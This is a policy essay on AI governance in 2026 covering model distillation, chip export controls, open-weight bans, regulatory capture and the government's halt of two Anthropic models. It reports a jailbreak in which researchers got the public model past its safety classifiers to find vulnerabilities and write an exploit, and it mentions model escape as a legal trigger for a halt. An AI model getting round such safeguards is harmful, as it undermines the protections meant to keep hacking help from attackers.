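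Here n is the number of tokens in a saved answer, and each p is the probability that the follower's model gave to the next token of that answer. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives each token a probability of 10%, and 0.69 if it gives each token 50%.

A follower saves money by skipping the leader's failures. Suppose a leader uses reinforcement learning to teach its model a skill, and the model at first solves a task once in 100 attempts. The leader pays for about 100 attempts to get one success to learn from. Once the leader's model can do the task, the follower can get a worked solution from it for roughly the price of one answer. The follower also skips many of the experiments the leader ran to find out which training works.

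If each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported produced 5,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, Moonshot would have paid about $510,000. Long coding sessions could multiply that several times, but the total would still be far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading company spends on a final training run.

Distillation doesn't remove the cost of pretraining or the need for chips and engineers. A developer that only imitated another model's answers would seldom surpass that model. K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding therefore suggests that Moonshot did a good deal of work of its own, whatever it took from Claude.

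Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate and objected to copying done secretly and on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions were possible. The leading American companies' terms of service forbid using their models' outputs to train a competitor. But a company in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce a contract against one in Beijing, so the practical defences are to block suspicious accounts and limit what the models' answers reveal.

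### Where governments can still act

Developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could look for these among the companies that supply chips, rent out computing, host the files, or develop, sell or use the model.

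| Possible chokepoint | Who can act there | Effect on copies of K3 | Effect on K3's successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | US and its allies | Small | Slower training |
| Rented computing | US, through chip suppliers and data centers | Small | Slower training |
| Download sites | Governments of the countries where the sites operate | Fewer places to get it | Fewer places to get them |
| Commercial hosts and users | Each government, in its own market | Much less paid use in that market | Much less paid use in that market |
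| The developer | China | None | Publication could stop |

Chip controls do little to limit the use of a model that is already public. A criminal group or a small foreign agency could rent the roughly 32 H100s needed to run K3. The controls matter for the next model because a developer needs thousands of chips to train it.

Until recently, Chinese developers could get around the export controls by renting computing time on chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether that covered renting out the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that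 selling computing capacity fell outside export rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

On November 16 BIS closed most of this gap. Under the new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates this at about 750 H100s. The rule applies to access through intermediaries, and to chips installed before the data center took on a Chinese customer. The US also now requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

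At a quarter of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 17 years to perform 10^26 operations. Training Kimi K2.5, K3's smaller predecessor, would take them almost a year. The limit would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at any one site to train a leading model. But it counts only chips at one data center or at linked ones, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would help with experiments, which take up most of a developer's research compute, but not with a single large run, whose chips must exchange results constantly.

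The rule also operates alongside American chip sales to China. By May, the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese customers, over a thousand times as many as one company can rent at one site without needing a licence. These are mostly older models than the GB300, but a developer with enough of them can still train a very capable system.

BIS may also face a challenge to its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rented computing. Congress has not passed the act, but BIS now says the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. This matters for the case against Moonshot, whose alleged use of chips in Thailand came before the new rule, when companies had good reason to think renting was legal.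 The alleged purchase of GB300 servers is the more serious charge.

### Download sites, hosts and customers

A government could order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model's files, but an order issued more than a day after release would leave many copies elsewhere. A user with a one-gigabit connection can download all the files of Moonshot's K3 in about three and a half hours. Moonshot could also keep offering the files from a server in China.

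Companies that sell access to K3 are easier to regulate. Most customers depend on one of these hosts, and in October there were only about a dozen. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may supply to a foreign firm. SiliconANGLE reported that the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese AI developers the year before, which would have effectively required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

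US sanctions that banned dealings with Moonshot would probably take K3 off the large American platforms without a separate order about hosting, because K3's licence requires the larger hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot. The same sanctions would have much less effect on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can host under the MIT licence without contacting the developer.

Cutting off hosts would hurt many ordinary businesses. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by two House committees. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around more than most, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, although it also excludes companies that run models on their own servers. Airbnb, DoorDash and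 the coding company Anysphere told the committees they chose Chinese models for their cost, performance and flexibility. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token.

These companies also take precautions. DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that the files it downloads have not been altered. The remaining risk is mostly dependence on Chinese developers, and Uren prefers the committees' proposal to develop American open-weight models over restrictions on Chinese ones.

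### What a ban would have to cover

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology. The answers depend on which act the ban forbids.

A US ban on publishing models would apply to Nvidia, Meta and Amazon but not to Chinese developers such as Moonshot. A ban on hosting would affect American cloud companies and drive some of their customers to hosts abroad. If Congress banned use, large companies would comply, but officials would have no practical way to check what millions of people run on their own machines. Enforcement would be harder for smaller models, which can run on a single computer.

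A ban would also need a rule for models that developers build from banned ones. Anysphere based its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If the ban covered derivatives, thousands of American developers would have to replace the models they started from. If it didn't, a company could avoid the ban by slightly retraining a banned model and renaming it.

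*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, quotes the reporter Tony Peng's usual objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate users. The article replies that officials must find some way to restrict models that fail mandatory safety reviews, because the reviews mean little if the government can't ban those models. This is a fair argument for keeping a dangerous model off the big American platforms, where most people would come across it, but it does little to address the threat from criminals and hostile governments, who would already have the weights.

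The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do. Officials have avoided the problem so far. A January 2025 rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published weights (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

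### Beijing's control over its own developers

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes. On October 16 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 items to China's list of restricted technology exports, 23 of them related to AI. Fourteen would be banned outright and 26 would require licences. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding security flaws. At about the same time, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the model that wrote working attacks on Firefox.

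The proposed thresholds for large models would cover K3. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists them as 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten best on relevant leaderboards. The Straits Times names K3 as an example, but describes the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. If that condition applies, the controls would be much narrower.

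The draft falls well short of a ban on open weights, because published technology would be exempt and open-source exports might get automatic licences. But it would give officials a legal basis for refusing licences. One requirement already applies. ChinaTalk found that while the ministries finish the rules, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. No earlier revision of the list required this. Transfers that must be registered include selling a technology or licensing it to foreigners. The draft leaves unclear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as licensing them abroad, and a cautious company would probably ask before posting.

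Under the proposal, installing a covered model abroad would count as an export, but access through a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers would stay outside the controls. A customer in India could keep using a large Chinese model, but might not be able to get their own copy and would then depend on access that could be withdrawn.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October article from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what the draft means for countries that want control over their own AI. CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open weights. Shivam writes that, with such a shift, Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen could no longer be sure of future releases or of their rights to deploy the models abroad and use them commercially. These companies would keep the weights they already have.

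Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so now. She thinks start-ups and research institutions around the world could lose the most, because they turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. The June order against Anthropic had already shown that Washington could cut off foreign customers too. Countries without a leading developer of their own can reduce the risk by using both American and Chinese models, but they can't remove it.

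### One publisher or ten companies

A single publisher abroad could be enough to defeat national rules. If Congress made every American developer remove a dangerous ability from its models, a Chinese company could publish a model with the same ability some months later, and users could run it anywhere, including in the United States. This worry is already more than theoretical because of GLM-5.3.

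Lawfare makes a similar argument about chip controls. Three years of tightening them did not produce a lasting American lead, and Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. The controls may have pushed Chinese companies to develop cheap models and give them away. Just Security notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face.

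The record doesn't prove that the controls failed, however, because nobody knows how close the Chinese companies would have come without them. Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute. A few months' delay also has some value, since defenders can use the time to fix their software.

One reason for optimism is that the foreign publishers are also few. The models Lawfare names as at or near the frontier come from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. These five and the five American companies with the most compute answer to only two governments. If Washington and Beijing required the same tests before anyone could publish a model above a certain capability level, the rule would apply to nearly every developer able to make one.

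An international agreement not to publish models that fail certain tests would be easier to verify than a limit on training. A government can't easily see what another country's data centers are computing, but everyone can see when a company publishes a model. Inspectors could download it the same day and check whether it should have failed the tests. It would be harder to detect a state that let its developers leak the weights anonymously and pretend it was an accident.

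China's Commerce Ministry defended its October draft by citing the danger that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, which is also a central worry in Washington. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that in July both governments began moving to restrict the same models. Chinese regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending weights abroad, while American officials considered limits on bringing them in.

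China and the United States have different interests in restricting open models. Open models bring Chinese companies users and influence abroad. At a Shanghai conference on July 17, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source, though he also warned about the speed of AI's progress. If China withheld the weights of its strongest models, some of those companies' foreign users would go to closed American models. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously access to chips.

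The number of companies would also grow over time, because the price of reaching a given capability keeps falling. An agreement between two governments could therefore delay publication of the newest dangerous abilities while developers elsewhere trail well behind. It couldn't keep those abilities scarce for many years, and it couldn't recall K3 or GLM-5.3.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

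In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. Axios reported that after a US-China summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December column by Thorbecke, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

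None of these announced commitments limits what a company may train, sets a test that a model must pass, or covers the publication of weights. The channel for AI incidents could still help a little with open models. If officials used it to pass on warnings like those Z.ai gave before releasing GLM-5.3, defenders in both countries would have more time to prepare, and neither government would have to give up authority over its own developers.

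## Whether regulation protects the largest developers

Washington and Beijing haven't agreed on tests for new models, so for now any binding rules for American developers have to come from Congress and the states. The companies that would have to follow those rules are helping to write them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls this "regulatory capture", the economists' term for an industry turning regulation to its own advantage. He thinks the leading developers want rules that they can afford to follow but startups can't.

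### Compliance as a fixed cost

Sacks most recently objected to the law that Amodei proposed on November 30. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Like the cost of training, the cost of writing a safety framework, paying an auditor and employing people to deal with regulators is much the same however much a developer sells. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year and each developer's sales are proportional to its budget.

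| Developer's yearly budget (illustrative) | Compliance as a share of the budget | Tokens sold | Compliance cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 10^15 | $0.02 |
| $1 billion | 2% | 10^14 | $0.20 |
| $100 million | 20% | 10^13 | $2.00 |

If customers pay $2.00 per million tokens, compliance takes 1% of the largest developer's revenue and all of the smallest one's.

A cost of this size would hardly affect who joins the frontier, because a newcomer already needs tens of billions of dollars. It would matter more to developers further behind. $20 million is about 9% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year, and 14% of what MiniMax spent. Companies like these publish the open-weight models that limit what the leaders can charge, so a rule that costs the leaders almost nothing could still weaken their competitors.

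Some compliance costs grow with the number of models. Sacks also argues that compliance is easier for the leaders because each sells a single family of models, while other businesses run many small custom ones. If every model needed a $500,000 report, a leader with three models would pay $1.5 million, and a company that adapts 40 open-weight models for its clients would pay $20 million. The second company would owe that much only if the law treated each adapted model as a new one. Other costs, such as monitoring for misuse, grow with the number of customers and give big developers no advantage.

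The $20 million figure is invented. Sacks and his critics mostly argue about how regulation could protect large developers, without citing what any developer has spent on compliance. California's SB 53 took effect only in 2026, so there has been little time for such evidence to appear. The best clue is Anthropic's case for the law. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the company's view that SB 53 would simply formalise what it and other AI companies already do. That suggests a small extra cost for the leaders, though a newcomer without a safety framework would have to build one.

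### Meat inspection and radio licences

The Stationers' Company asked for printing rules that suited its richest members, and later industries have done the same. Malone, in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, summarizes economist Patrick Newman's account of the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat. In 1906 they and the law's sponsor mainly disagreed about who should pay the inspectors, and they got the Treasury to keep paying. In Newman's reading, the large packers kept their free inspection while their smaller competitors took on new requirements.

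Malone's newsletter is partisan, and the account gives no market shares from before and after the law, so it can't show that inspection made the industry more concentrated. But who pays matters for AI as well. If the government paid for evaluations, small developers would avoid a large part of the fixed cost, and evaluators would have less reason to please the companies they examine.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, draws a similar lesson from radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Broadcast licences originally came with expectations about diversity, competition and fairness, which the industry gradually persuaded officials to weaken or drop. Wheeler concludes that licensing shut out competitors and enriched licence holders.

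Radio stations are an imperfect comparison for AI models, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and one has to be excluded, while AI models don't interfere in this way. Wheeler's account of equipment standards is more useful. Any device that emits a radio signal, even a talking Elmo doll, must meet the commission's technical limits, but anyone whose product meets them may sell it. Such a standard still has a fixed testing cost, but it doesn't limit the number of producers.

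### Size tiers and the jump at the line

Most American proposals, including SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, deal with the fixed cost by giving small companies lighter duties or none. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under rules like these, the developer with a $100 million budget pays little or nothing.

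Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark made this argument when Sacks first accused the company of regulatory capture, in October 2025. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports Clark's view that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". His argument is a good answer to the worry about very small companies.

The harder case is a company just below the revenue threshold. Suppose one earns $480 million a year and keeps 10% of it, or $48 million, as profit. If its revenue grows to $520 million and it enters a tier where compliance costs $20 million a year, its profit falls to $32 million. Its revenue has to reach $680 million before its profit returns to $48 million. A company growing 20% a year would need almost two years to get there. One growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose fourteenfold in a year,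 would need about seven weeks.

The jump is therefore a bigger problem for a specialised developer with steady sales than for a future rival to OpenAI. Such a company might limit its growth, or sell itself to a larger firm that already pays for compliance, which would make the industry more concentrated. The FRONTIER Act softens the jump by adding up revenue and spending over 36 months, so one good year doesn't necessarily move a company into a higher tier. Lawmakers could also phase in the duties as a company grows.

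A fixed compute threshold can also become too low, since it covers more developers every year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some of them may be unable to comply. Sacks thinks lowering the threshold for frontier models could cover a large part of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). His concern is reasonable for laws that use only a compute threshold, since 10^25 operations of pretraining cost roughly $25 million. But under Anthropic's framework, a startup above that level would stay exempt until it also passed the revenue or spending test.

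### The shortage of assessors

Size tiers do not increase the supply of people who can assess a frontier developer. The newsletter amuseonx compares the problem to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The example is hypothetical, but the worry is reasonable because many of the people able to audit frontier training work for the developers.

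METR recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining one question, whether AI research there was speeding up. If a full assessment also took one team 11 weeks, and the law required two a year for each developer, a team working 44 weeks a year could serve two developers. Five developers would then need three teams, and ten would need five. With so few teams needed, new assessors would have little reason to enter the market, so a developer that becomes subject to the law later may find every team busy.

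A queue for assessors does the most damage when a developer can't release a model until its assessment is finished. The FRONTIER Act calls for regular assessments of the largest developers, so a late report would not automatically delay a model. Gottheimer's bill sets a deadline after which the company may go ahead. The law Amodei wants would let government agencies or approved outsiders block a model, and a shortage of assessors under that law could be expensive. A developer with an annual budget of $100 million would spend $75 million during a nine-month wait for approval, several times the $20 million compliance cost.

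The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study assessors every year. amuseonx calls this useful but late, because the study would come after the shortage had formed. It suggests that assessors publish their waiting times and give written reasons when they reject a developer. It would also let developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, so that they don't have to repeat a year's work. These are sensible ideas, but the last one also makes it easier to leave a strict assessor for a lenient one, so it needs a regulator that checks the assessors' work.

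Assessors' independence is a related problem. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told the leading developers to stop pretending that METR was independent, claiming that its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff were too close. Whether or not he is right about METR, so few people are qualified that most assessors will have some connection to a company they examine.

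Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, with the bodies competing on cost and methods. He thinks philanthropists would fund them more reliably than Congress funds agencies, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls with too little money and outdated computer systems. Competition would add assessors but also give developers more chances to choose a lenient one. Ball promises safeguards against that.

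### What the developers have asked for

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take a licence away. His request became critics' best-known evidence of regulatory capture. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Wheeler objects in a Brookings article that a licence is "an act of exclusion" and that licensing only the biggest developers would not cover everyone else's use of AI. People could also avoid licensing by using freely available open models, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence. Wheeler would keep Altman's proposed agency and standards but drop the licence.

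The developers have had more success making rules lighter. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener revised his bill SB 1047, partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions. Ding notes in *Anthropic thinks benefits of California's AI bill may outweigh costs* that the new version dropped a planned state oversight board. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, but the governor later vetoed it.

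A year later most AI companies opposed SB 53, although it required little more than safety policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and was meant to spare smaller providers. Albergotti reports that OpenAI warned the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a simple requirement and led to years of lawsuits over new building. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could accept it.

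OpenAI had become more favourable to regulation by September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, though not the whole bill. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that federal rules should target the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. Vice President JD Vance said that month that he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

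These audits seem unlikely to keep small rivals out, since the yearly audit applies only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. OpenAI may have had another reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act. That act would mostly use private assessors hired by the company, while Gottheimer's bill would add a government review before release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

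These sums alone don't establish which rules the companies wanted. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Nvidia, which sells chips, has its own disputes with Washington over exports. The three companies' quarterly total is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same period, but few small developers could afford to spend as much.

Some influence is hard to avoid because the companies know more than the officials. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, who thinks governments are so far behind that they often don't know what questions to ask. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, replies that the government should collect information from AI companies without letting them write the rules. That is a good principle but hard to follow, since the people who supply the facts also choose which ones to stress.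 Ball points out that capture needn't involve corruption, because regulators who know less than the companies tend to defer to them. He worries just as much about other interest groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, which could press a central AI regulator to protect their work from competition.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside evaluators. It would also let the government stop a dangerous model, though on narrower terms than the FRONTIER Act.

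| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order; the developer can then demand a hearing and go to court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks |
| Harm that justifies a halt | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, and only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
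| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the department; no licence |
| State laws | No new state duties in the areas it covers | Overrides some existing laws, including much of SB 53 |

Mother Jones objects that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is very high, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft bill, and Anthropic says it took them from California law. The two bills differ more in who decides and how much the government has to prove. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not defer to the department's findings and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks blocking a model could become harder than it is under existing law.

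Critics also attacked the rules for evaluators. Under the draft, developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, but thought that without licences evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper on entity thresholds, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

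The critics objected especially to the draft's limits on state law. Anthropic had written in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. Alex Bores argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than Anthropic's framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

Anthropic might have had reasons other than profit for wanting a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, before the June order against its newest models. Bullock thought it could make sense to limit emergency powers if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Such distrust would explain the role for a court, but not the missing licences or the limits on state law.

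Two days after Politico's story, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company would revise the draft bill's wording on state laws, reconsider its risk thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He also pointed out that the draft let a court halt a model's internal use. thezvi reproduces much of Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and accepts that the court provision is a big improvement on earlier proposals. But thezvi notes that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the draft's thresholds for a halt, because it neither killed 50 people nor caused $1 billion in damage.

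### Keeping rivals out or escaping strict rules

Rules can benefit the leading developers by burdening smaller competitors, as Sacks claims, or by being too weak to change what the leaders do. The evidence that rules are too weak is much stronger. Companies helped remove the oversight board from SB 1047, most of them opposed SB 53, and Anthropic's draft combined a high bar for government action with limits on stricter state laws.

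The evidence that developers want to keep rivals out is mainly Altman's licensing proposal and the request for an antitrust exemption. A company seeking protection from startups would gain little from SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act's audits, which fall mainly on companies its own size. Ball is wary of a central AI regulator, but he says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. As a venture capitalist, Sacks has his own interest in startups, but that doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs.

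Amodei's November proposals are the best evidence against both kinds of capture. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would burden the leaders most, because only they have models powerful enough to trigger it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic has not yet written this proposal as a bill, and its October draft shows how much a developer's proposal can weaken when it is put into legislative text.

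Regulation could also protect the leaders by shielding them from lawsuits. In September Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting government approval to replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over a harmful product. Amodei's November plan would keep developers liable for carelessness, and Cimino says the draft would preserve state liability law. Ball's plan, however, would protect developers that chose certification from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A startup that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits that its certified rivals could avoid.

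## What governments do with control over a few developers

The leading developers have considerable influence in Washington, but the government can take their products off the market at short notice. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026 using export controls, which no administration had previously applied to the use of an AI model.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software against attack.

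On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

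Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick gave no reason, set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties. "Foreign person" covered anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had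 switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government backed down in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

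In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick got commitments from Anthropic that no statute required of developers. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short.

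### How serious the jailbreak was

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. It supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

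Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the results of these tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of line with the report. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day.

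In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials described something much worse, saying that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. They also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One said the company claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

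Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question, since it named the models it tested and the government published nothing. People who were not on the calls cannot tell whether the company dismissed a reasonable request. Anthropic had also made its own product sound dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought a company that kept describing its models as munitions had supplied the government's argument.

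### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Officials do this privately through "is informed" letters, which they have often used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

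Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner. They also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* addresses the hardest part of the government's case, foreigners inside the United States. Export rules treat "releasing" technology to such a person as an export to their home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The government could reply that a rival might distil the model from enough answers, but the essay points out that the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct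 the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make Fable's answers a release.

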